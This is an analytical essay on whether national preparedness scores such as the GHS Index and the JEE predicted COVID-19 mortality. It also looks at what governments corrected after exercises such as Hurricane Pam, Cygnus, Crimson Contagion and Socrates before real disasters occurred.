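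The World Health Organization (WHO) started its Joint External Evaluation (JEE) after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16. It assesses the capacities that countries must maintain under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement from 2005. A country volunteers, scores itself, and then reviews the scores with a visiting team of outside experts. Each item receives a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain). The experts can question officials and visit laboratories, so a JEE score depends less on documents than a GHS Index score does. But they still rely heavily on documents and on what officials tell them, and they do not watch the country handle an outbreak. Governments also send WHO an annual self-assessment, known as SPAR.

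Countries with high GHS Index scores also tend to have high JEE scores, according to *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, which covers 96 countries. If both measures failed to predict COVID-19 deaths, that would therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than if one had failed.

### The early results

The 2019 GHS Index ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both soon had some of the highest official death tolls in the world, although Britain had rehearsed for a pandemic several times. Early analyses also found that countries with higher scores reported more infections and deaths. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) describes these findings but reports a result more favourable to the index.

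*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in *The Lancet*, used estimates for 177 countries and territories that allowed for cases and deaths missing from official counts. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, and covered January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. They adjusted infections for factors such as altitude, population density, season and income, and deaths per infection for factors such as age, body weight, smoking and air pollution. They then compared the remaining differences between countries with 12 measures of pandemic preparedness, including the JEE and the GHS Index and their components, and with measures of health care, government and society.

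None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful association with infections or with deaths per infection. Infection rates were lower, however, in countries where people trusted their government and one another more, and where there was less corruption. Among middle-income and high-income countries, vaccination rates were also higher where these conditions held. If the relationship were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 40% (uncertainty range 24% to 51%), and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%.

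Trust could reduce infections by making people more likely to stay at home when asked, which governments can't fully enforce. The size of the effect is much less certain. People may trust each other more in countries where institutions work well for other reasons, and those institutions may explain some of the reduction in infections that the model attributes to trust. Bollyky and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they could not explain most of the variation in infection rates.

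### Why reported deaths mislead

Official counts miss the largest share of deaths where health systems are weakest. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared official counts up to the end of 2021 with IHME's estimates of the true totals. High-income countries had reported about 75% of their estimated COVID-19 deaths and 28% of their estimated infections. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa had reported about 9% of deaths and less than 0.5% of infections. After adjustment for income, a 10% higher GHS Index score was associated with a death count about 11% more complete.

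Suppose COVID-19 kills 1,000 people per million in a well-prepared country and 2,000 per million in a badly prepared one. If the first country records 75% of these deaths and the second records 9%, their official figures will be 750 and 180 per million. The badly prepared country will appear to have about a quarter of the other's death rate, although its true rate is twice as high.

Age also distorts the comparison, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people than to young ones, and countries with high scores tend to be rich and have older populations. In the *Lancet* study, a country's age profile accounted for about 47% of the variation in deaths per infection, far more than any other factor.

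The 2024 study also corrects for both problems in turn, looking at the first 100 days of each country's epidemic and adjusting for income throughout. A GHS Index score 10% higher was associated with 3% more reported deaths. With IHME's estimate of all COVID-19 deaths in place of reported deaths, the same difference in score was associated with 7% fewer deaths. After a further adjustment for age, it was associated with 16% fewer, the only one of the three results clearly distinguishable from chance.

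### The comparative mortality ratio

Ledesma and colleagues' 2023 study is the most detailed defence of the GHS Index as a predictor. Its measure of how badly a country fared is the comparative mortality ratio:

*Comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths in the country ÷ the sum, over all age groups, of (reference death rate for the age group × number of people of that age in the country)*

The denominator is the number of people who would have died in the country if each age group had died at the same rate as in the United States, which the researchers chose as the reference country. A ratio of 1 means the country had as many deaths as the United States would have had with the same mix of ages, and a ratio of 2 means it had twice as many.

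Suppose an invented country has 9 million people under 65 and 1 million older people. In the reference country, COVID-19 killed 0.1 of every 1,000 younger people and 10 of every 1,000 older people. At these rates, the invented country's expected deaths are 900 among the young and 10,000 among the old, or 10,900 in all. If it had 21,800 excess deaths, its ratio of excess to expected deaths is 2. A second country has the same total population and the same 21,800 excess deaths, but 3 million older people. Its expected deaths are 30,700, and its ratio is about 0.7. Both countries lost the same share of their people, but the second did much better given the age of its population.

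Detailed death rates by age existed for only 22 countries, all in Europe, North America and north-east Asia. Using American rates rather than those of another country in this group made little difference, because ratios based on any of the other 21 correlated almost perfectly with the American-based ones. But some evidence suggests that the risk of death rose less steeply with age in poorer countries. If so, the American rates underestimate expected deaths in young, poor countries, which makes their ratios too high. Many of these countries also have low scores, so the error would make the index look more accurate than it is.

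### A result that depends on the estimates

The researchers compared these ratios with GHS Index scores in 183 countries, using IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.11 before the adjustment for age, which is indistinguishable from zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. There were many exceptions, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 15% of the variation. After allowing for income, the researchers found that a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

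Then they repeated the analysis with two other sets of excess-death estimates, from WHO and *The Economist*, and the relationship disappeared. For every five points, the ratio changed by 0.07 with WHO's figures and 0.01 with *The Economist*'s, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

The three sets of estimates differ most for countries with the poorest data. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Almost no country in sub-Saharan Africa has reliable national death records, and many in Asia lack them too, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because the other two follow reported COVID-19 deaths more closely, and reported deaths are far too low where records are poor. In Zambia, a study that tested the bodies of the dead found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths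 as the official count.

That objection to the other two sets is fair, but it does not show that IHME's figures are right. Where death counts are missing, a model must estimate deaths from other facts about a country. If those facts resemble what the index measures, some of the correlation may come from the model. Nobody can say with confidence whether the index as a whole predicted mortality until someone finds a better way to count deaths in low-scoring countries.

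The researchers tested 57 measures, and with so many tests a few will look important by chance. They therefore set a strict p-value threshold of 0.0009. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if there were really none.) Once the analysis includes income, the overall score has a p-value of 0.0015 and misses the threshold. Only seven measures pass. One concerns agreements between neighbouring countries on health emergencies, and the other six are the risk environment category and parts of it.

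Three of the eight researchers worked for NTI, which produces the index, and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, helped lead its development. The paper lists the NTI affiliations at the end but declares no competing interests. The researchers published the two analyses that went against their conclusion, but their claim that the study "confirms" the value of preparedness is too strong given those results.

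The *Lancet* study used estimates from the same institute and found no link between preparedness scores and outcomes, so the choice of estimates can't explain the whole disagreement. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for many more national characteristics, while Ledesma and colleagues adjusted only for age and income. There is a reason to adjust for smoking, for example, because a country's smoking rate affects its COVID-19 deaths and has little to do with emergency plans. But a capable health ministry may have brought smoking down, in which case the adjustment removes part of the ministry's benefit. Studying infections and deaths per infection separately also makes a modest benefit harder to detect. A country with 10% fewer infections and 10% fewer deaths per infection has 19% fewer deaths overall, but each 10% difference could be too small to distinguish from chance.

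### Plans, exercises and effective government

The components of the index are more informative than the total, because they separate having a plan from other kinds of preparation. These are the results from the 2023 study with IHME's figures:

| Component | Correlation with the mortality ratio | p-value after adjusting for income |
|---|---|---|
| National public health emergency plan | −0.23 | 0.10 |
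| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 | 0.03 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | 0.001 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | Below 0.0001 |

Countries with a national plan tended to have slightly lower mortality, and having a plan accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality. Among countries with similar incomes, the association was hard to distinguish from chance. Government effectiveness, meaning how well a government makes and carries out policy, was a much better predictor, accounting for about 36% of the variation.

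The estimates are too uncertain to show whether plans or exercises protected people better. The difference between −0.23 and −0.12 is small for a sample of this size, and the order reverses after the adjustment for income, when the estimated benefit of five extra points is 0.11 for exercising plans and 0.05 for having one. The scores are also a poor measure of quality, since a country earns credit when researchers find public evidence of an exercise, however easy the exercise was. If few countries have such evidence, the scores vary little, which makes a benefit hard to detect. In 2021, 176 of the 195 countries had not published and implemented a general plan for public health emergencies, according to NTI's *Advancing Collective Action and Accountability Amid Global Crisis* (2021).

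The finding about government is more robust. The risk environment was the only category still associated with lower mortality when the researchers switched to estimates from WHO and *The Economist*. The 2023 study also obtained nearly identical results with the 2019 edition, which came out before the pandemic. This helps rule out hindsight, because the research for the 2021 edition ran from August 2020 to June 2021 (NTI, 2021), when analysts could see which governments were struggling and might have marked them down.

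The evidence on trust is more mixed than the *Lancet* study suggests. In the 2023 study, public confidence in government was associated with lower mortality, but trust in health advice was not once the analysis adjusted for income. The two studies measured trust differently, and survey data on trust are missing for many countries.

JEE scores show a similar contrast between kinds of capacity. Ledesma and colleagues' 2024 study includes them, again with IHME's figures and adjustments for age and income. In the first 300 days of an epidemic, a 10% higher score for detecting disease was associated with 27% fewer deaths. For the response score, the reduction was 4%, which could easily have been due to chance. The ability to find infections quickly may matter more than having arrangements on paper for what comes next. Outside experts may also be able to judge a laboratory more accurately than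 a response that has not yet happened.

### Rich countries and islands

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) avoids modelled deaths by including only countries with unbroken monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, 59 in total. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher GHS Index scores had lower excess mortality. When the researchers divided the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the relationship weakened, and in most years it was no longer distinguishable from chance in either group.

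The average score was 58 in the advanced economies and 47 in the emerging ones, which also had more excess deaths, so much of the pooled relationship reflected a difference between richer and poorer countries. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index indicates a country's general capacity better than it predicts which of two similar countries will do better. In a further analysis of 2021 that included all six categories at once, only early detection and the risk environment were clearly associated with lower mortality.

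A modest relationship is easy to miss when 59 countries are split into two small groups. The 2024 study included more countries and found that higher scores went with fewer deaths in all four of the World Bank's income groups, although no group's result was conclusive by itself. The index may therefore contain some information beyond a country's wealth. If so, it adds only a little, and the evidence for this again depends on IHME's estimates.

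Islands also complicate the comparison, because many small island states have low scores but can close their borders more easily than countries with long land frontiers. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined 193 countries and territories over 2020 and 2021. After adjustment for age, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 194 in other countries. Analysing islands and other countries together partly hides how the index performs in each group. When researchers separate them, higher GHS Index scores go with lower mortality among the countries that are not islands, but there is no clear relationship among islands.

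Boyd and colleagues also identified five places that openly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Together they had slightly fewer deaths than expected in normal times, with excess mortality of −2.1 per 100,000, compared with 166.5 elsewhere. But the comparison includes only five such places, four of them islands, and ends before China abandoned its controls in late 2022. Longer border closures were associated with lower mortality on islands, but the relationship weakened when the researchers adjusted for corruption. They found no such relationship among non-island countries.

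A checklist that experts write before a crisis will contain their assumptions about which strategy is right, and the index's assumption about border closures was questionable. In the 2021 edition, a country scored better if it had not restricted trade or travel because of an outbreak. This follows the International Health Regulations, which discourage unnecessary restrictions. It makes sense for most outbreaks, because a country that expects others to close their borders has a reason to hide an infection. But for an island facing COVID-19, early closure was among the most effective measures. In the 2023 study, this item had no relationship with mortality.

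### Were the scores meant to predict anything?

Stoto and colleagues argue that capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". They also defend the scores on the grounds that no one designed them to predict outcomes. WHO created the self-assessments to hold governments to their obligations under the International Health Regulations, and the JEE to help countries identify gaps and find donors.

Capacity could matter and still be a poor predictor of outcomes. Suppose a country's protection equals its capacity multiplied by the share its government uses. A country with a capacity of 80 that uses 30% of it has a protection of 24, while a country with a capacity of 40 that uses 80% has 32. The second country does better, although more capacity would have helped both. If the share used varies enough between countries, the correlation between capacity and outcomes could fall close to zero.

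In Ledesma and colleagues' 2023 study of 57 high-income countries, the United States had the highest GHS Index score, but 40 of the others had lower mortality ratios. The United States had many laboratories and specialists, but regulations delayed testing, states followed different strategies, and officials gave conflicting advice. It ranked only thirtieth in the group for its risk environment. This was a warning, but the overall score obscured it, particularly in 2019, when the index gave the risk environment less weight.

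Some island states with low scores did well by keeping the virus out. They did not need much of what the index measures, at least while their borders stayed shut. It is more defensible to claim that these capacities help once a disease is spreading than that they are necessary. If they do help, scores should have some relationship to outcomes among countries with similar wealth and quality of government. The evidence for such a relationship is weak, though it is better for detecting disease than for planning a response.

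The 2023 study tested each component in a separate analysis and adjusted only for income, so its results cannot show how much each component contributes independently of the others. Stoto and colleagues cite the study in support of their argument, but they report that it found the risk environment to matter most after controlling for the other components. Stoto later worked with Ledesma and Nuzzo on the 2024 study.

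The argument that these tools are meant to measure capacities, not predict outcomes, works better for the JEE than for the GHS Index. A health ministry that learns it has no laboratory able to test for a dangerous fever can take that finding to a donor, whether or not its total score predicts pandemic outcomes. NTI is less consistent, because the passage making this argument in its *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) opens by saying that most countries with high scores had lower pandemic mortality. If lower mortality is evidence for the index, then the analyses using WHO's and *The Economist*'s estimates, which found no such pattern, are evidence against it.

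Stoto and colleagues also argue that a measure meant for accountability has to concentrate on laboratories, because governments can hold each other accountable for building them but not for having trustworthy leaders. That is reasonable, but it leaves out other things an outsider can check, such as how long officials take to agree on a decision and whether a test result reaches the person who needs it. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, called for assessments of this kind that reflect how countries operate under real stress, including the points at which coordination and decisions may fail.

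### What NTI has changed

NTI has revised the index twice in response to COVID-19. For the 2021 edition, it gave all six categories equal weight because the health system and the risk environment had proved more important than its experts had assumed. The African edition of July 2026 covers 54 countries and has 190 questions, and NTI no longer ranks the countries.

One revision to the scoring addresses the difference between having a plan and being able to respond. Until 2021, a country could earn at most two points for its national emergency plan. It now earns two points if there is no evidence that anyone has funded the plan and three if there is. Funding does not guarantee a trained team, but it brings a country closer to having one than a written plan alone does.

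According to NTI's *The Africa Health Security Index* (2026), the average African score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5 in 2026. Detection improved most, by 20 points, while the risk environment, the category with the best record of predicting COVID-19 mortality, fell by 1.7. The average is 33.4 out of 100 for response planning and 22.9 for exercising the plans. Seven countries newly published evidence that they had committed money to health security, but 18 that had previously published such evidence no longer did.

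### What cross-country data show about the three claims

The data support a narrower claim about prediction than critics of the indices often make. Published emergency plans and the available records of exercises predicted COVID-19 mortality poorly. Total scores may have had some predictive value, depending on which death estimates are right, but much of that came from countries' wealth and quality of government. These findings cover only one disease, and the pandemic lasted long enough for politics and public patience to matter a great deal. Scores could better predict how countries handle a small outbreak, where the task is to find and isolate a few dozen people.

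These studies cannot test the substitution claim, because none of them records what a government spent or how often its staff trained after it finished a plan. The mild correlation between national plans and better outcomes does not count against substitution either, since competent governments probably write more plans and also respond better.

Testing the scoring claim requires evidence from after grading begins, and the African scores provide some. They are consistent with grading having encouraged governments to build capacity. Fifty-two of the 54 countries now have emergency operations centres, and more countries monitor waste water for disease than before. But because researchers use only public sources, a government can also raise its score by publishing an existing regulation online. South Africa's biosecurity score rose from 6 to 54 in five years, but the score alone is not enough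 to tell how much of the rise reflects changes in laboratories. COVID-19 also gave governments a reason to invest, regardless of the index.

The GHS Index grades nearly every country, so researchers have no ungraded group for comparison. The JEE allows a better comparison because countries volunteered for it in different years. A researcher could compare countries that volunteered early with similar countries that volunteered late, using a measure that does not count toward the score, such as the number of days between the first case of an outbreak and the laboratory result that identifies it.

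## Disasters that had been rehearsed beforehand

Records of exercises can show what officials do after they learn of a particular weakness, which national scores do not. A dated after-action report lists the faults found in an exercise. If a similar disaster follows, investigators can check which faults people had corrected by then and which appeared again. Good records exist for a hurricane exercise in Louisiana before Katrina, two British epidemic exercises and an American one before COVID-19, and several exercises in Manchester before the bombing of the city's arena in 2017.

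### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that also trap any water that gets over them. In September 1998, Hurricane Georges turned away from the city at the last moment, and a year later state officials began work on a plan for a direct hit. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 review of the response to Katrina, describes their attempts to fund it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not answer their first request for money in August 2000. A contractor began gathering information in late 2001, but disputes over budgets, staff and the scope of the work delayed the project. More money arrived in March 2004, but officials had to spend it by the end of September.

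From 16 to 23 July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies worked through the effects of an imaginary hurricane called Pam. Exercises normally test an existing plan, but the organizers had only six weeks to prepare, so they used this one to write the plan. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 in need of evacuation. Hospitals filled up, and their generators failed before anyone could move the patients. Within two weeks of the last session, a contractor turned the participants' notes into a 120-page draft plan.

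The draft left many questions open, including how to move so many people. FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it later committed to the project. At the transport workshop in late July 2005, participants estimated that they had done less than 10% of the planning for buses. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a hurricane reached land, and a FEMA transport supervisor thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. The head of the city's emergency office said that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina arrived, but no level of government had arranged the buses.

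Other parts of the unfinished plan helped. Rescue crews followed its method and took thousands of people from the floodwater to the nearest high ground. Other teams were supposed to drive them from there to medical screening centres, and the state opened two of the three centres planned. But without buses, many people spent days on patches of dry ground with no food or water. A workshop held days before the storm had refined the plans for the screening centres but had not found a way to evacuate flooded hospitals, and that problem also recurred.

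FEMA warned in slides on 27 August that Katrina could be worse than the hurricane in the Pam exercise. The House Select Committee on the disaster took the exercise as evidence that every level of government had recognised the danger. The Senate's review, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that officials had successfully used some of the draft plan but had ignored many of its warnings or done too little about them.

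FEMA thought the original proposal for the exercise too expensive, so the state dropped six topics, including evacuation before the storm. Wayne Fairley, a FEMA official, told Senate staff that the state felt it "had that segment in hand" because it already had an evacuation plan, routes and maps. This is relevant to the substitution claim, because officials did give a written plan as a reason for doing less work on a subject. The loss was small, because it was only one topic in an exercise, and they had to cut something. Nobody had given much attention to the days after landfall, so it was sensible to spend scarce money there. But according to a study FEMA published in 2002, about 100,000 people around New Orleans had no transport, so maps of evacuation routes were little use to them.

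### Alice and Cygnus

Britain had more time to act on its findings. In February 2016, officials held Exercise Alice, which concerned MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes the scenario, in which three hospital patients became 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The participants wanted to know more about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a diagnostic test with a plan to expand its use, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

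The Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, did not assign these actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant later said that officials had partly pursued some of them. Officials never produced the paper on South Korea, and the department paused its work on quarantine when it reviewed its priorities. The association that represents local councils did not learn until autumn 2022 that Alice had taken place.

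Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days. They responded to the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough to cope. Officials also relied on their memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 instead of consulting their plans. The overall conclusion was that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

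A committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, but nobody at the meeting mentioned that conclusion. At the committee's request, officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was due to finish by early 2018. The board completed a draft emergency bill and some of the work on excess deaths. It then did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, after the first wave of COVID-19, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, including planning for a surge in demand for health and social care.

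Preparations for a no-deal exit explain part of the delay, though the board had missed its deadline before they took priority, and the inquiry concluded that it would have finished late anyway. The preparations also had some benefits. Two former ministers told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to pandemic work and had learned more about the supply of medicines.

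Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. He assumed officials were doing the work, since they had "a resourced structure to make it happen." Yet a year before he took office, the official in charge of civil emergencies had warned that the programme lacked resources. Hancock's account is the most direct testimony in any of these cases that arrangements on paper can reassure a leader. But he had an interest in giving it, because it shifts blame onto the people who briefed him, and nobody can tell whether he would have pressed harder without the board.

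Even if Britain had completed every action, it would still have had no rehearsed way of stopping a new disease. Cygnus began too late in its imaginary pandemic for anyone to practise containing the virus. Before 2020, Britain had never held an exercise that included mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown, and the public health agency's testing system was built for a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection. The inquiry found that nobody in the health department or its agency had considered the question of quarantine, raised during Alice, together with the question of scale, raised during Cygnus.

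Many of the weaknesses were also older than either exercise. In June 2003, after the first British case of SARS, participants in Exercise Shipshape noted the importance of contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. The inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves". This conclusion is close to the substitution claim, but the inquiry based it on how little had improved over the years. It did not compare that record with what Britain would have done without the exercises, and the short staffing and competing emergencies it described could also explain the inaction.

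South Korea, by contrast, prepared after a real outbreak. Following MERS, it added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it used them in January 2020. A real outbreak may persuade a government to spend money where a simulated one does not. But a real outbreak can also leave officials falsely confident, as the mild swine flu pandemic did in Britain.

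### Crimson Contagion

From 13 to 16 August 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a functional exercise called Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of bird flu in China and carried it home. The exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first US case, in Chicago. By then, forecasters expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Like Cygnus, the exercise started in the seventh week, so it skipped the period when containment is most likely to work.

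HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes serious gaps in the country's readiness for a pandemic. Federal plans put HHS in charge of the response, but the department could not assign tasks to other departments and had no money to pay for their help. It would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified a dangerous new strain. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same imports. States did not know how to request supplies. Officials were unsure whether the Stafford Act, the main law on federal disaster relief, could apply to a pandemic.

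HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, and the official who directed the exercise signed the covering letter for the final version on 9 December. American health officials learned of the outbreak in China three weeks later, on 30 December, according to the majority report of the Senate's homeland security committee, HSGAC (2022). HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons. This criticism is weak when applied to the shortage of factories, because nobody could have built them in the time available.

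The criticism is fairer for decisions that needed only agreement. Officials could have settled in advance who would lead and drafted a request to Congress for money. Congress did not approve its first emergency funding for COVID-19, about $8 billion, until early March 2020, and the president first used the Stafford Act for the pandemic on 13 March. Participants in earlier events in the same series had already been confused about that law before the uncertainty in August. According to the Senate report, experts had warned about gaps in pandemic planning for decades.

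The covering letter asked participants for solutions that could be "written into policies, plans, procedures, and systems". Such solutions are the right remedy for unclear authority, but they would not have produced any masks. The exercise may also have had benefits that no list of corrections would include. Dozens of people from Connecticut's health department took part, and Government Technology reported that many of them went on to lead the state's response to COVID-19. It is unknown whether Connecticut did better as a result.

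### Manchester

At 22:31 on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the foyer of the Manchester Arena as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving a concert. Another 116 needed medical treatment. The region's health services had rehearsed for mass casualties twice that spring. On 22 March, 108 health responders, most of them commanders, took part in Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise about two simultaneous incidents with around 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff managed 187 simulated casualties in real time after an imaginary bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport.

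Participants in both exercises tried out a new plan for distributing casualties, which set in advance how many patients each hospital would take. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. The plan was still in development on the night of the bombing, but managers used it. One interviewee said they would not have done so without the confidence gained from Socrates. Another said the plan saved time because ambulance controllers did not have to ring each hospital to ask how many patients it could accept.

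Staff had also corrected some of the faults they found, including basic problems with the supply of blood, which they fixed in the weeks between the exercise and the attack. Hospitals had realised they needed more radiology in their emergency plans. One clinician had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and reported making different decisions that night because of it.

The survey gives weaker evidence than the interviews that the exercises helped. Staff who had taken part in an exercise rated their personal training more highly than staff who had not. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was the only clear one among 18 measures of how the response had gone. The two groups rated their own performance about equally and were equally clear about their roles. The exercises may have made little difference, or their benefits may have spread, since staff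 who had not attended worked beside colleagues who had and followed the same plan. The survey also relied on volunteers judging their own work. Three of the five researchers had worked in the government department that delivered the exercises, although they were not on the delivery teams.

Of the 28 Socrates participants who answered the survey, 24 (86%) said the exercise had improved their ability to respond, compared with five of 13 (38%) for Elsa. Three of those five had attended both exercises. These results are only weak evidence that acting out a response teaches more than discussing it, because the numbers are small and Elsa was aimed at commanders, while most of those surveyed did operational jobs.

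Three-quarters of the people surveyed worked for hospital trusts and only five for the ambulance service, but the worst failures that night happened before patients reached hospital. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing, published his findings on the emergency response in November 2022. Fire crews arrived more than two hours after the explosion, and too few paramedics went into the foyer. The police duty officer, who was in charge at first, had too much to do. He declared that a terrorist gun attack might be under way but did not tell the ambulance and fire services. Saunders concluded that one of the victims would probably have survived if the response had been better.

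In May 2016, a year before the Manchester Arena attack, the police took part in Winchester Accord, a simulated terrorist attack at a large shopping centre near Manchester. The duty officer was overloaded, and communication with the ambulance and fire services broke down. Over the next year the police did not do enough to give some of the duty officer's tasks to other people. During the real attack the duty officer was overloaded again, and the response at the scene failed as it had in the exercise. The city's hospitals did improve after exercises held before the attack.

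### Which faults people corrected

| Exercise | Time until the event | Corrected or usable by then | What recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | 13 months | Methods for rescue and medical screening | No buses for rescued people, no way to empty flooded hospitals |
| Alice | Nearly 4 years | A few actions, in part | No plan for quarantine on a large scale |
| Cygnus | Just over 3 years | Draft emergency bill, some work on excess deaths | Too little spare capacity in health and social care |
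| Crimson Contagion | Under 5 months | Some officials with recent practice | Late funding, unclear leadership, scarce supplies |
| Winchester Accord | 1 year | Too little to relieve the duty officer | Overloaded duty officer, other services not told |
| Elsa and Socrates | 2 months | Casualty distribution, blood supply | Few faults that hospital staff reported |

The cost of a correction and the number of organisations involved seem to matter more than the time available. Manchester's hospitals corrected more in two months than the Department of Health did in nearly four years. The staff who ran a hospital's blood supply could change how they worked without asking a minister. Providing six hundred buses required drivers, contracts and an agreement between the city, the state and FEMA about who would pay. Exercise Alice produced a list of actions that nobody was responsible for carrying out.

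A long gap between an exercise and a disaster could even do harm. People in Manchester remembered Socrates clearly, and one interviewee wondered whether the response would have gone as well six months later. A longer gap also makes it more likely that another emergency will take staff away from correcting faults. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities, so a government that corrects faults only when nothing else is happening will correct few of them.

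These explanations fit all the cases without assuming that exercises make people complacent. In each case, writing a finding down did not give anyone the money or authority to act on it. Complacency may have played some part in Britain, as Hancock's testimony suggests, but Louisiana's officials kept asking for money after Pam and did not get it in time.

### Exercise Pegasus

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months and an action plan within six. Britain held its next one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. The ministerial statement *Pandemic Preparedness* (UK Parliament, 2025) called it the largest simulation of a pandemic in the country's history. It involved every government department and took place mainly on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October. Participants responded to several phases of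 a pandemic, which addresses one of the main faults of Cygnus. A minister said in the House of Lords' *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026) that each phase had mobilised 6,000 professionals and that a final phase, on recovery, would follow in summer 2026.

Less is public about what went wrong in the exercise. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* uses some early findings and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which the Readiness Board was supposed to review before COVID-19. But the government describes it as a strategy for rebuilding readiness, not a plan for responding to a pandemic. The government scheduled the full report on Pegasus for winter 2026, more than a year after the main exercise days. The delay is shorter if counted from the recovery phase, but local planners have still had to wait far longer than the inquiry wanted for a full account of the early phases.

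Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat peer, said in the House of Lords debate that local resilience forums, in which councils and emergency services plan together, report being clearer about their roles since the Pegasus exercise. He said they also report lacking the money to keep the staff who trained for it. If that is right, some of the readiness gained in the exercise will be lost as those staff leave.

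In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* called the government complacent and the country underprepared for a range of threats. It criticised existing plans because they deal with one emergency at a time. Preparations for leaving the European Union interrupted the work on pandemics for the same reason. Outsiders can now follow some of the work, which is a clear improvement. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard on the inquiry's recommendations, whereas the councils' association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court.

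### The limits of case histories

Investigators usually study an exercise because a disaster followed it and the response went badly, so neglect may look more common than it is. Suppose a government holds 20 exercises on different dangers, each exposing 20 weaknesses, and can fix only 100 of the 400. If one of the dangers occurs, an inquiry will probably find that about 15 of the 20 relevant weaknesses had not been fixed. That looks like negligence, even if officials chose the best 100 to fix given what they knew. This defence is weaker for Britain, where exercises had been exposing the same weaknesses since 2003 and ministers were told in 2017 that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced.

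The opposite bias also exists because inquiries seldom record cases in which officials corrected a fault and the next emergency passed without trouble. Manchester's hospitals are an exception because researchers happened to be interested in the exercises themselves.

Hindsight also makes the scenarios look closer to the real events than they were, because people tend to remember the parts that matched. Pam's planners predicted 67,000 deaths, while Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion were both about influenza. In Crimson Contagion, existing antiviral drugs worked against the virus and a stockpiled vaccine could serve as a first dose, but doctors had neither for COVID-19 in early 2020. Following every recommendation from that exercise would have provided more masks and a clearer chain of command, but not a test for a new coronavirus.

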